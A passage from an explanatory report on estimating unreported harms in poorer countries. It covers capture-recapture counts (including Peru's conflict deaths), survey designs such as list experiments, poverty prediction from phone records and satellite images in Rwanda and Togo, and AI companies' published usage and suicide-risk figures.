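| Every match is correct | The radio presenter writes down a nickname | Too small | Too high |
| | Two women with the same name look like one person | Too large | Too low |
| The lists are independent | The presenter sends callers to the legal aid office | Too large | Too low |
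| | The lawyers tell their clients to stay off the air | Too small | Too high |
| Every family has the same chance of being on a given list | Families in town find it easier to reach both the office and the radio station | Too large | Too low |
| | The radio reaches the north and the lawyers work in the south | Too small | Too high |

Small matching errors change the estimate considerably. If a clerk misses two of the eight matches, it rises from 277 to 356, and if the clerk adds two false ones, it falls to 226. Telangana's software made the second kind of error when it matched a rickshaw puller to a car owner with a similar name. Both lists must also contain only real cases. If a third of the radio callers were too well off to qualify, they would lengthen the list without adding to the overlap, and the estimate would be about 50 per cent too high. Somebody therefore has to visit the families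 on the lists before calculating the estimate.

Unequal chances of being listed are harder to deal with, because careful work on the lists does not remove them. Suppose the district has 400 wrongly dropped families, 100 in the town and 300 in remote villages. The legal aid group lists 48 town families and 12 remote ones, and the radio hears from 32 town families and 8 remote ones. The lists still have 60 and 40 families, but the expected overlap is now about 16, nearly all in the town. The formula gives 146, little more than a third of the true number.

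Statisticians can reduce this error by *stratification*, which means dividing the population into groups and estimating each one separately. For the town, with 15 families on both lists, the estimate is 100, which is exactly right. For the villages, the overlap will probably be zero or one, so Chapman's formula gives 116 or 58, and neither estimate is reliable. Stratification works where the lists overlap enough, but they tend to overlap least in the places that most need an estimate.

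Some families, like the widow's, have no chance of being on any list because they don't know that anyone made a mistake. Capture-recapture estimates only the number of families who might have complained, so it leaves these families out.

Most of these problems lower the estimate when the same people find it easy to get onto every list, as in the town. This is probably the usual case in a poor district. If the matching is careful and the lists cover the same area and period, the ministry will find it hard to dismiss 277 as an exaggeration.

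### A third list

You can't tell from two lists alone whether they are independent. Suppose the local schools also know of 50 wrongly dropped families, because the children have stopped coming to class. Of these 50, 11 are on the legal aid list, 7 are on the radio's list of callers, and 3 are on both. If the two lists were independent, we would expect about 1.5 families (11 × 7 ÷ 50) to be on both, so the lists are probably linked.

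The school list also allows a correction:

1. Among the 50 school families, 3 legal aid clients called the radio and 8 did not. Of the families who were not clients, 4 called and 35 did not. The odds of calling were therefore about 3.3 times as high for clients (3/8 against 4/35).
2. Assume that the same ratio holds for families the schools don't know about.
3. Among those, 13 clients called the radio and 36 did not, so the odds for clients were 0.36. For families who were not clients, they should be 0.36 ÷ 3.3, or 0.11.
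4. Twenty families who were not clients called, so about 182 did not call. Those are the families on no list.

Adding the 119 known families gives an estimate of 301. This is much closer to 400 than the earlier estimate of 146, but it is still too low because the schools also reach the town more easily than the villages. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the data, and would be about 240 if two families were on all three lists instead of three. Each additional list makes it possible to test and correct for more of the links between lists, but it also spreads the known cases across more combinations of lists, many of which contain no cases.

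### Counting the dead in Peru

The best-known uses of capture-recapture on human harm estimate killings. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, an American non-profit, used lists from six organisations to estimate how many social leaders were killed in Colombia in 2016 and 2017, and found that the number had risen (*Killings of social leaders in the Colombian post-conflict*, 2019).

A larger and more contested case is Peru, where the state fought Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, between 1980 and 2000. Eighteen people worked on matching a truth commission's six lists of the dead and found 21,951 different victims. In 2003 the commission estimated that 69,280 people had died, and attributed 46 per cent of the deaths to Shining Path and 30 per cent to the state.

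Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, describe why the lists were hard to combine. The state was responsible for 93 per cent of the deaths on one human rights group's list and Shining Path for 2.5 per cent, but Shining Path was responsible for 51 per cent of those on the commission's own list. Nearly all the known Shining Path killings were on the commission's list alone, so there was almost no overlap from which to estimate their total. The commission's statisticians instead estimated the total killed by both sides and subtracted their estimate for the state. They also merged the four smallest lists into one, which lost the information in the overlaps between them.

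In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendón reanalysed the commission's data and estimated about 48,000 deaths in total, with the state responsible for more than Shining Path. Manrique-Vallier and Ball replied that his analysis had severe statistical deficiencies. Ball had led the commission's study, so he was partly defending his own work, although they openly acknowledged that study's untestable assumptions in their 2019 paper.

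A seventh list provides better evidence than either side's credentials. A government programme collected names between 2001 and 2006, independently of the commission. The agency later closed and its digital archive was lost, so Manrique-Vallier and colleagues rebuilt the list from published PDFs with text-recognition software. It had 20,468 names. Adding it to the six older lists brought the number of known victims to 34,962, so about 7,460 of its names, or 36 per cent, were already known. If we treat the older lists as a single list of 21,951 names and the new one as the second list, the simple formula gives 21,951 × 20,468 ÷ 7,460, or about 60,000 deaths.

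The full analysis uses up to seven lists, a model that allows for unequal chances of being listed, and separate estimates by region and perpetrator. Its conservative estimate is 58,234 deaths, with an interval from 56,741 to 61,289, and its more liberal one is 65,958, with an interval from 61,462 to 75,387. Both are below the commission's figure but well above Rendón's. The seven lists document 17,687 people killed by Shining Path and 12,901 killed by the state. The estimates that include undocumented deaths also attribute more killings to Shining Path than to the state.

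Without regions, the model estimated the total at 80,562 and killings by the state at 33,840. With twelve regions, the estimate for the state fell to 17,621, probably because different organisations had worked in different places, which made the overlaps too small when the regions were combined. Because the choice of regions could change the estimates this much, two of the researchers ran the calculations without showing the results to the third, who drew the regional boundaries from knowledge of the war.

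Those intervals, like the ones for excess deaths in the pandemic, assume that the model is right. The two published estimates differ by almost 8,000 deaths, and their intervals don't overlap.

### Why incident databases make poor lists

AIID, AIM and AIAAIC draw on similar sources, which limits their use as separate lists for estimating unreported cases. Richards and colleagues note that AIAAIC relies mostly on news and trade media, as the other two do, and Agarwal and Nene found that its reporting process resembles AIID's. All three will miss a case that nobody covers and are likely to include one that a large newspaper covers.

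The American cases of chatbots and suicide illustrate the effect. For 2025, AIID had six entries about individual people and AIM had three separate cases. If two of AIM's three were also in AIID, Chapman's formula would give 7 × 4 ÷ 3 − 1, or about eight cases in the whole United States. That may be a fair estimate of how many such cases the press reported in enough detail for a database, but not of how many people were harmed. Most African countries have too few records for this calculation, since AIID has on average about one for each.

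The lists need to come from sources that reach people by different routes. For wrongful refusals, the sources could be lawyers, schools and clinics. For scams, they could be police reports, a mobile-money company's complaints file and a consumer group's hotline. Each list has to record names, dates and places well enough for someone to match them, but it doesn't have to be about AI.

### Rare harms in a survey

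A survey can find people who have never complained to anyone. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for harms too private or too diffuse for incident reports to pick up. But most surveys are too small to detect rare harms.

Suppose 0.5 per cent of a country's adults lost money to a voice-cloning scam last year. A survey of 1,200 adults would include about six of them. If it finds six, sampling error alone means the true rate could be from 0.2 to 1.1 per cent, or about 20,000 to 110,000 victims in a country with 10 million adults. If it finds none, the rate could still be as high as 0.25 per cent.

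To estimate the rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the survey needs 1.96² × 0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 0.001² respondents, or about 19,000. That assumes interviewers pick people one by one from the whole country. In practice they visit clusters of neighbours, who tend to resemble each other, so each extra interview adds less information. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), which describes a survey that the polling company Gallup conducts for the British safety charity, gives the correction as a *design effect*:

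design effect = 1 + (c − 1) × ρ

Here c is the number of interviews per cluster and ρ measures how alike neighbours are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With ten interviews per cluster and ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the survey needs about 36,000 respondents. For comparison, Afrobarometer (2026), a research network that surveys public opinion across Africa, conducted 50,961 interviews in 38 countries in its latest round.

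Harm from a single AI system may be more clustered than opinions are. For example, if a church put metal roofs on a whole village after a flood, the model may have dropped most of the village. With an intracluster correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the design effect would be 5.5, and the survey would need over 100,000 interviews.

A larger sample doesn't correct wrong answers. Suppose 0.5 per cent of people were victims of a scam and all of them say so, but one in a hundred of the other respondents misunderstands the question or recalls a scam from three years ago. The estimated rate will be 1.5 per cent, three times the true one. The same error hardly matters for a common harm, since it would turn 30 per cent into 30.7. For rare harms, a few follow-up questions about what happened would probably improve the estimate more than several thousand extra interviews.

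Sampling only people known to be exposed saves most of the cost of a survey. Of the 400,000 families that the hypothetical ministry scored, 5 per cent were wrongly refused, and a random sample of about 1,800 from the ministry's list would estimate that rate to within one percentage point. No such list exists for harms such as scams, which can reach anyone with a phone.

People in countries with weak official statistics still answer surveys, which helps in estimating unreported harm. In the 2025 World Risk Poll, the median response rate was 70 per cent in Central and Western Africa and 72 per cent in Eastern Africa, against 3 per cent in Northern and Western Europe, where Gallup telephones people instead of visiting them. But the sample depends on official figures. Where a recent census exists, Gallup gives larger places a higher chance of selection. Where it has only the names of villages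 or wards within a region, it gives each the same chance and corrects with weights afterwards, which makes the results less precise. It may also leave out places that interviewers can reach only on foot, by animal or by small boat.

### Harms that people hide

Some victims won't tell an interviewer the truth about harms such as sextortion, in which someone threatens to release intimate pictures unless the victim pays. Image generators let offenders do this with fake pictures. A *list experiment* lets people report such a harm without revealing to the interviewer that it happened to them.

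The researchers divide the sample at random into two halves. Interviewers read the first half four harmless statements, such as "I have lost a phone" or "I have changed my SIM card", and ask only how many are true. They read the second half the same four plus a fifth, "Someone has threatened to share intimate pictures of me". Respondents never say which ones are true. If the average count is 1.80 in the first half and 1.84 in the second, then about 4 per cent of people have had such a threat. The harmless statements should be chosen so that all four are rarely true of the same person, because anyone who answered "five" would reveal that they had been threatened.

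Protecting privacy in this way makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1, the 4 per cent estimate from a sample of 1,200 would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 38,000 people, compared with fewer than 400 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

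A list experiment is therefore worth doing only when a harm is fairly common and many people are likely to deny it. The World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025), a survey of how people use money and phones, offers a plausible case. In low- and middle-income economies, 9 per cent of phone owners said they had received offensive messages, photos or videos. In a few African countries, including Kenya, Ghana and Senegal, more than 20 per cent did. Women were no more likely than men to report this. That may be accurate, but women may also judge such messages differently or keep quiet about them. If the true figure for women were 18 per cent instead of 9, a list experiment with 3,000 women would probably show it, with a margin of error of about 7 points. A typical national survey interviews fewer women than that, but several countries could pool their samples.

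For a survey of sextortion in one country, a cheaper precaution is to let people enter their answers on a tablet that the interviewer can't see. This protects them less than a list experiment does, but it gives a more precise estimate from the same number of respondents.

### Asking about the event

Asking people directly whether AI has harmed them would produce little useful information. In a survey of more than 3,000 South Africans, 37 per cent had never heard of AI and another 36 per cent had heard of it but knew very little about it, according to The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025). The survey was part of the Human Sciences Research Council's annual study of social attitudes. Interviewers used each person's preferred official language, so poor translation is unlikely to be the main reason for the low awareness.

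Better knowledge of AI would help only a little, since someone like the widow, who dealt only with a clerk, would still not know that a model was involved. People who have heard a lot about AI may also blame it for an ordinary clerical error. A survey that asked about AI would then find the most harm where people had heard the most about it, even if more harm had occurred elsewhere.

Interviewers can ask about the decision or event instead. For the benefit, they might ask:

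- Has any regular payment to this household stopped in the past two years?
- In which month did it stop, and which office handled it?
- Did anyone give you a reason?
- What did the household own at the time?

The widow can answer all of these questions. The researcher then checks whether AI played a part by finding out whether the ministry was using the model in that office in that month, and whether her answers about the roof and livestock would have led to a refusal under the old rules. If the ministry introduced the model in some districts before others, the survey could also compare how many entitled families lost payments in the earlier and later districts. Both methods require knowing where and when the ministry used the model, and the researcher can get this for the whole country from one official but not from the 1,200 respondents.

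Scams are harder to estimate because the evidence usually disappears when the call ends. Interviewers can still ask victims what they noticed, such as whether the caller sounded like a particular relative who turned out not to have phoned. Some of those callers will have been people imitating the relative over a poor connection, so the answers would give an upper limit on the number of scams that used a relative's cloned voice.

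The wording of a survey question can exclude the cases that matter. According to the World Bank's published questionnaire data, the Global Findex asks phone owners whether, in the past twelve months, they had a call or message from "someone you didn't know" asking for money. This is a good question because it asks about an event, which people can report without recognising the technology. But a mother who heard what sounded like her daughter asking for money may well answer no, because the caller didn't seem to be a stranger.

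### What the large surveys ask now

Several international surveys now include questions about digital risks, though few of them ask whether anybody suffered harm.

The Global Findex comes closest to measuring unreported harm. In low- and middle-income economies, 19 per cent of phone owners had received a request for money from a stranger as part of a scam or extortion attempt, and the average was about 30 per cent in both Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. Interviewers asked those people whether they had sent the money, and few had. In Ghana, one of the exceptions, 8 per cent of phone users had paid and another 32 per cent had been contacted but had not paid, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline.

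With about 1,000 interviews per country, Ghana's true figure could be about 6 to 10 per cent rather than the reported 8, or a little wider with clustering. Even the low end means that roughly a million Ghanaians sent money to a scammer in one year. INTERPOL's largest operation identified 87,858 victims in cases from across Africa. The two counts don't cover the same thing, since many of the Ghanaian losses were probably small and some of the requests may have been honest begging, but the comparison suggests how few victims appear in police records. It can't be used to estimate harm from AI, because the survey question covers every kind of scam.

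In late 2024, Afrobarometer telephoned 1,200 internet users in each of seven African countries. Sunderland, Torsu and Asunka (2026) report in *Africans are increasingly online* that half worried "somewhat" or "a lot" about online activity that aims to steal or destroy their personal information, and that 31 per cent had clicked on links in unfamiliar messages in the past year. The share who worried ranged from 29 per cent in Tanzania to 69 per cent in Angola.

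Worry is a poor measure of harm, however. Angolans were the most worried, but they were also the most likely to say they knew how to protect themselves and to have clicked on unfamiliar links. Their worry could reflect greater danger or greater awareness. A telephone survey of internet users also leaves out people without phones, who may be the ones a ministry scores.

The World Risk Poll has the widest reach, with 143,459 interviews in 140 countries and territories in 2025, and it asks about harm that people have actually experienced. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) lists ten sources of serious harm in the latest round, including food, traffic, crime, work and wildfires, but none is digital. Respondents could mention a digital risk only in an open question about the greatest danger in daily life, where one of the answer codes is internet and technology. The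 2021 poll asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the country over the next 20 years, so the answers are forecasts rather than reports of harm.

Each of the ten harms personally affected between 7 and 19 per cent of people in the rounds from 2021 to 2025, according to figures in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Quiet Hazards* (2026). A sample of 1,000 can measure harms that common. It could also measure scam losses if they are about as common as in Ghana. Wrongful refusals by one ministry's model would be too rare in the general population to measure this way, so they would need a separate survey.

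Research ICT Africa's *After Access surveys* (2026) announced a survey of Kenya and Rwanda with the most detailed questions on AI so far. The questions cover how often people use AI, how skilled they think they are, what they use it for, and how they expect it to affect jobs and productivity. The announcement lists no questions about harm.

| Survey | Closest question to AI harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
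| Global Findex, 2024 (World Bank) | Did a stranger phone or write to ask for money, and did you send it? | 19% of phone owners in low- and middle-income economies were contacted |
| Afrobarometer phone survey, 2024 (Sunderland and colleagues) | How concerned are you about harmful online activity? | 50% somewhat or very concerned |
| World Risk Poll, 2025 (Lloyd's Register Foundation) | Serious harm from ten sources, none digital | No figure for digital harm |
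| South African social attitudes survey (The Conversation) | Have you heard of AI? | 37% never had |
| After Access, 2026 (Research ICT Africa) | How often do you use AI, and what effects do you see? | Data due by the end of 2026 |

Adding a question to an existing survey is far cheaper than starting a new one. Lloyd's Register Foundation invites outside organisations to propose questions for the World Risk Poll, but the module has to fit into ten minutes, and the Foundation and Gallup dropped a set of questions on transport from the 2025 round for lack of space. Before that round, Gallup tested the new questions on 90 people in eight countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil, to check that people understood them as intended. Such testing would be especially useful for questions on digital harm, because a word like "scam" may cover different things in different languages.

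Governments can also be an obstacle. In Kuwait, Morocco, Niger, Oman, Saudi Arabia and Tajikistan, Gallup did not ask whether the national government was well prepared for a disaster, presumably because the subject was too sensitive. Asking whether a ministry had wrongly cut off poor families would be at least as sensitive. Asking whether any regular payment to the household has stopped is much less likely to draw an objection, and it is the version the widow can answer.

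## Phone records, satellite images and AI companies' usage logs

Surveys reach a few thousand people every few years, while phone companies, satellites and AI companies collect data on millions of people every day. Economists use some of this data to estimate poverty and growth. It serves as a *proxy*, something they can measure in place of what they want to know.

The invented ministry's scoring model already uses proxies. For example, it uses a metal roof as a sign of wealth, which is misleading in the widow's case. Anyone who uses a proxy needs to know how closely it matches a direct measurement and what could make it less accurate.

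### Wealth from call records

A phone company's *call detail records* log who contacted whom, when, and through which tower. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), a study from rural Togo, notes that operators typically also record how much data customers use and what they send by mobile money. The records don't include what people said.

Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015), in *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, used a year of such records from Rwanda's largest network to estimate how rich each of its 1.5 million subscribers was. They worked in four steps:

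1. They phoned a random sample of 856 subscribers, asked about 75 questions on housing and possessions, and combined the answers into a wealth index. With each person's consent, they linked the index to that person's phone records.
2. A program turned every subscriber's records into several thousand measures, such as the number of contacts, the timing of calls and the distance travelled between towers.
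3. A type of regression that discards unhelpful measures found the combination that best predicted wealth in the sample.
4. They applied that formula to everyone else on the network.

Among respondents held back for testing, the correlation between the wealth the formula predicted and the wealth people reported was 0.68, where 1 is perfect. The phone records therefore accounted for about 46% (0.68 squared) of the differences in wealth between people.

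Some of the patterns make intuitive sense. The University of Washington's information school (UW iSchool, 2016) describes "flashing", in which a poorer person rings a richer friend and hangs up at once so that the friend will call back and pay. Someone who makes many very short calls is therefore more likely to be poor. If the operator made calls free, flashing would stop and the formula would overestimate the wealth of people who used to do it.

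The estimates were much better for places than for people. Average predicted wealth had a correlation of 0.92 with a government survey of 12,792 households across Rwanda's 30 districts, and 0.79 across village-sized clusters of households. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the typical error for one person is 50 per cent and the errors are unrelated, the typical error in the average of 400 people is 2.5 per cent. Averaging doesn't remove an error shared by everyone in a district, such as one caused by a local price promotion. Part of the high correlation comes from the large wealth gap between town and countryside, although Blumenstock and colleagues still found a relationship within each.

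The phone survey took four weeks and cost $12,000, while a typical national household survey takes 12 to 18 months and costs more than $1 million. The 2010 government survey was also closer to the estimates from 2009 phone data than to the previous government survey, from 2007. The phone data would therefore have been a better guide to the poorest districts in 2010 than a good survey that was three years old.

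### How Togo chose whom to pay

In April 2020 Togo launched Novissi, an emergency programme that paid people about $20 a month by mobile money. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. The programme began with informal workers around the capital, whom the government identified from the voter roll. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the system they helped build to extend the programme to the countryside.

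There was enough money for 29 per cent of the people who registered in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. A machine-learning model ranked the registrants by poverty, using between 857 and 1,042 measures of how each person used the phone. To train it, the researchers interviewed 8,915 rural subscribers by phone in September 2020. They could not practically measure everything a household consumes by phone, so they estimated consumption with a proxy means test, the technique Kenya uses for health insurance.

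They then compared the model with other ways of choosing the same number of people. The table shows each method's exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29 per cent it would miss. The second column comes from a simulated nationwide programme, tested on a survey that measured consumption directly.

| Method | Missed, rural programme | Missed, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 70% | 71% |
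| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger units) | 61% | 55% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Index of household possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37% |

The last three methods need a register with facts about every household, which Togo lacked. Aiken and colleagues report that the phone model cut exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent compared with choosing recipients by place, and raised them by 9 to 35 per cent compared with using a register. These are relative changes, so a fall from 67 to 53 per cent is a cut of 21 per cent, and an increase from 37 to 50 per cent is a rise of 35 per cent.

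Suppose 1,000 subscribers apply, 290 of them are poor enough to qualify, and there is money for 290. The government would pay 136 of the poor applicants if it chose recipients with the phone model, 113 if it chose by prefecture and 84 if it drew lots. With the phone model, the other 154 poor applicants would get nothing, and 154 better-off applicants would be paid instead. The 154 people wrongly missed would be about 15 per cent of everyone the model scored, three times the rate assumed for the invented ministry.

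These error rates are estimates. The rural test defines "poor" using the proxy means test, which explains only about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption nationwide. A version built for rural areas alone explained 17 per cent. The rural test also favours choosing by prefecture, because a household's prefecture is one of the proxy means test's inputs.

Novissi automated a decision about who would eat better in a pandemic, and it made the same kind of error as the ministry in the widow's case. Its errors would also have been harder to contest, because nobody in a village can check a score that combines a thousand features of someone's phone use, whereas neighbours can tell a public meeting whether a family owns a car. Much of the score reflected where a person called from. Its correlation with the proxy means test was 0.41 using all the features and 0.35 using only the location measures.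 A poor family in a place where phone users were mostly better off could therefore miss out.

Whether the model did harm depends on what it is compared with. It missed more than half of the poorest people, who were entitled to help because of their poverty, but it reached more of them than the methods the government had been considering. A ministry should publish both results, because reporting only the second would make its system look better than it would to the people it missed.

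### The people the model never scored

The table covers only people with phones. In Togo's 2018–19 household survey, 65 per cent of those interviewed owned one. In rural areas, 71 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women did. Aiken and colleagues found no systematic difference in how often the model wrongly excluded women and men. But they could check this only for households whose phone records they had, so the result does not account for women without phones.

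Phone ownership was one of several obstacles to receiving Novissi payments. About 40 per cent of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to sign up, and 72 per cent of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts. About 27 per cent of registrations came from SIM cards with no outgoing calls or texts in the preceding months, so the model had no data to score. The model correctly identified 61 per cent of the poor people who registered. If poor voters got through each step at these rates, Novissi would have paid about 13 in every 100 of them (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.73 × 0.61). A perfect model would have raised that only to 21, so an audit of the software alone would have missed most of the exclusion.

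Phone sharing, the subject of *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021), also makes the scores less reliable. If the widow borrowed her brother's phone and SIM card, the model would estimate a mixture of his wealth and hers. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that accuracy also varied by region and attributes this to differences in wealth and phone use across the country.

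Models of this kind go out of date quickly. When Aiken and colleagues trained a model on the 2018–19 survey and tested it on people they had interviewed in 2020, the share of payments that would have gone to the right people fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, nearly the whole advantage over choosing by prefecture. Between the surveys, people had changed how they used their phones, and the pandemic had made some of them poorer. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019.

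People may also change their behaviour in response to the model. Aiken and colleagues tested a simpler rule that paid whoever spent least on calls and texts, and it did much worse than the full model. They warn that people could game this rule if the government used it repeatedly, for instance by making most of their calls from a second SIM card. Phone spending would then become a poorer guide to wealth.

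### Light at night

Since the 1970s, satellites have recorded how brightly each part of the Earth shines at night, and the digital archive starts in 1992. Richer places generally use more light, so in countries with weak national accounts, growth in light can provide a second estimate of economic growth.

Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, showed how to combine the two:

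estimated growth = λ × official growth + (1 − λ) × growth predicted from light

The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how far one trusts the official figure:

λ = (φ − ρ²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here φ is the share of the variation in official growth rates that is real, not error, and ρ is the correlation between official growth and growth in light. For 30 countries with very weak statistics, Henderson and colleagues put φ at 0.59, and their results imply a ρ² of about 0.21. That gives a λ of 0.48, so official growth and the estimate from light get about equal weight. For low- and middle-income countries with better statistics, λ is 0.85.

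If the invented country's government reports growth of 6 per cent a year and its lights suggest 2 per cent, the estimate is 0.48 × 6 + 0.52 × 2, or 3.9 per cent. The next table shows some of the real results for 1992–93 to 2005–06. (Henderson and colleagues apply the weights to the logarithm of total growth over the period, so the simple sum gives slightly different answers.)

| Country | Official growth per year | Predicted from light | Combined |
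|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 10.0% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| Ghana | 4.6% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Nigeria | 4.0% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Burundi | −0.7% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

Myanmar's result is plausible, since its military rulers had reason to exaggerate growth. Burundi's needs more care, because its predicted growth of 2.89 per cent a year contains almost no information about Burundi. The prediction comes from a line fitted to 113 low- and middle-income countries, in which the logarithm of GDP growth over the 13 years equals 0.365 plus 0.327 times the logarithm of growth in light. For a country with no change in measured light, the line predicts growth of 2.85 per cent a year. Burundi's prediction is therefore close to what a typical country with unchanged lights reported. WHO's estimate of Chad's pandemic deaths similarly reflects what usually happened in countries like Chad.

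Nobody knows how much of the variation in official growth is real, so the weights also depend on a guess. Henderson and colleagues assumed 90 per cent for the countries with better statistics. Burundi's combined growth rate would be about 0.8 per cent a year if the true share were 100 per cent, and about 1.9 per cent if it were 60 per cent.

The method assumes that errors in official growth are random, and in Ghana and Nigeria they probably weren't. The light data lowered both countries' growth estimates, but rebasing later raised their GDP sharply. Some of the missing activity may have existed from the start, in which case official figures understated growth less than they understated the level of GDP. Even so, the correction probably went the wrong way. Nigeria's measured light must have fallen by about 30 per cent for the line to predict 1.9 per cent growth. Fewer gas flares at its oil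 wells or more power cuts could have caused that drop without any fall in output. Henderson and colleagues left Equatorial Guinea out of their main analysis because nearly all its light comes from gas flares.

Night-time light is most useful where no other figures exist, such as for a single city or a region at war. It can't show harm from a scoring model. If 20,000 families spread over 50 districts each lose $20 a month, spending falls by $4.8 million a year, which is too little for any satellite to detect.

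### Poverty maps from satellite images

Newer maps estimate wealth from high-resolution satellite images. By 2022, researchers had published such estimates for all low- and middle-income countries. Togo chose its poorest cantons using estimates for squares 2.4 kilometres wide. The machine-learning models behind Togo's estimates used Demographic and Health Surveys from neighbouring countries to learn which visible features go with wealth.

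These maps show detail that would be too expensive for a national survey to collect, but they are less accurate than they look. Across Togo's cantons, the correlation between the satellite estimates and surveyed consumption was 0.57, though the true correlation may be higher because the survey had few households in each canton. In the rural programme, choosing cantons from the satellite map missed more poor people than choosing larger prefectures from an ordinary survey.

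Aiken and colleagues also compared the satellite map with canton averages from the phone model. The two had a correlation of 0.84 with each other, but only 0.57 with the survey. Noise in the survey could explain the difference. But both proxies may also reflect the same thing, such as how close a place is to a town, and so match each other even where both are wrong. For this reason, agreement between two proxies is weaker evidence than agreement between a proxy and a household visit.

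A model trained on satellite images may also treat a metal roof as a sign of wealth. If a church had paid for a village's metal roofs, the village could look well off both in the hypothetical ministry's scores and on the satellite map used to check them. The check would then seem to confirm that the ministry had been right to refuse the widow.

### What AI companies publish

AI companies' own logs are the best source on exposure to chatbots, and Microsoft's estimates have the widest coverage. The company's *AI Diffusion Report* notes that AI use is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little training data, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

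Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published a different measure in September 2025:

usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the world's working-age population

An index of 1 means that people in a country use Claude as much as expected for its population. Singapore scored 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

Anthropic measures how much people use one product, and its index for Singapore is 23 times Nigeria's. Microsoft estimates how many people use any AI product, and its latest figures, 64.3 per cent for Singapore and 10.1 per cent for Nigeria, differ by a factor of about six. The choice of measure affects harm rates. If both countries had the same number of chatbot injuries per million working-age people, Nigeria's rate per unit of use would be about six times Singapore's by Microsoft's measure and 23 times by Anthropic's.

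OpenAI has published less by country. Its September 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* used software to sort a sample of messages by topic, without any person reading them. It also grouped countries by income and found that use was growing fastest in the poorest ones. A ministry or statistics office, however, needs the number of users in its own country, by age and language.

### Counting without reading

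Companies can't let outsiders read private conversations, so they have built automatic ways to count what the conversations contain. For its January 2026 index, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer fixed questions about anonymised transcripts. The questions covered the skills of the user and the AI, how complex the task was, how much the user left to Claude, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. Analysts then work with totals instead of individual conversations.

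The same technique could count possible harms. For example, it could help a health ministry estimate how often chatbots gave people with a fever advice that contradicted national treatment guidelines. But a model that handles a local language badly may both give wrong advice and miss the error when it analyses the transcript. Before the count is used, clinicians who speak the language should read a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts from users who have agreed to this.

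Samples of usage logs may also include too few conversations from small countries to measure a harm. Suppose a country has 0.2 per cent of the world's working-age people and an index of 0.2. A worldwide sample of a million conversations would include about 400 from there. If one in 700 conversations involved a certain harm, the sample would probably contain one such case or none. Analysts usually suppress groups that small to protect privacy, so the figure would probably not be published. A company could solve this by drawing a larger sample from that country alone.

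Some outside researchers can now propose their own studies of usage data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed studies, the company collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. Anthropic acknowledges that such data is "concentrated in a handful of labs". A statistics office could apply through the same channel, but the company would still decide whom to accept and would collect the data on its own product.

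### Three thousand people a week

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent is one of the few published figures that a country could try to apply to itself. In a country with 2 million weekly users, it gives 3,000 people a week. A health minister could reasonably use that as a reason to ask OpenAI for the national figure. As a national estimate it is fragile, for several reasons:

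- *Age.* Suppose the rate is 0.3 per cent among users under 25 and 0.1 per cent among older ones, and that a quarter of users worldwide are under 25. The average is 0.15 per cent. If 60 per cent of the country's users are under 25, its rate is 0.22 per cent, or 4,400 people.
- *False alarms.* At rates this low, a detector that wrongly flags one user in 1,000 would account for two-thirds of the 0.15 per cent. The true figure would then be about 1,000 people.
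- *Missed cases.* If the detector recognises only half of the people in distress, the true figure is 6,000. The share it misses is probably higher in languages it has seen little of, and where people speak of suicide indirectly.
- *Users.* The 2 million may count accounts rather than people, which matters where families share a phone.
- *Who uses chatbots.* In a poor country, early users are probably richer, more urban and better educated than the population, and the rate among them may not match that of users elsewhere.

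Multiplying the weekly count of 3,000 people by 52 does not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks. The number of different people in a year could be anywhere from 3,000 to 156,000.

The figure measures exposure, or how often people use the chatbot in situations where a bad answer could be dangerous, rather than harm the chatbot has done. Most of these people were presumably in distress before they opened the app, and some may have got good advice. To estimate harm, an analyst also needs the share of bad answers, as in the American case study of chatbots and self-harm.

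OpenAI could remove most of this uncertainty without revealing any conversation by publishing the count for each country with enough users, along with the detector's error rates in the main local languages. With 3,000 people flagged, chance would move the count by only about 100 either way, so detection errors would matter far more than sample size.

### Could these data replace official statistics?

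Phone data cost far less than household surveys and give estimates for much smaller areas, so a finance minister facing cuts in aid might conclude that the country no longer needs the surveys. Blumenstock and colleagues point out that Angola held no census between 1970 and 2014, while its official population grew by more than 400 per cent. In such a country, a rough current figure is much better than an exact one from decades ago.

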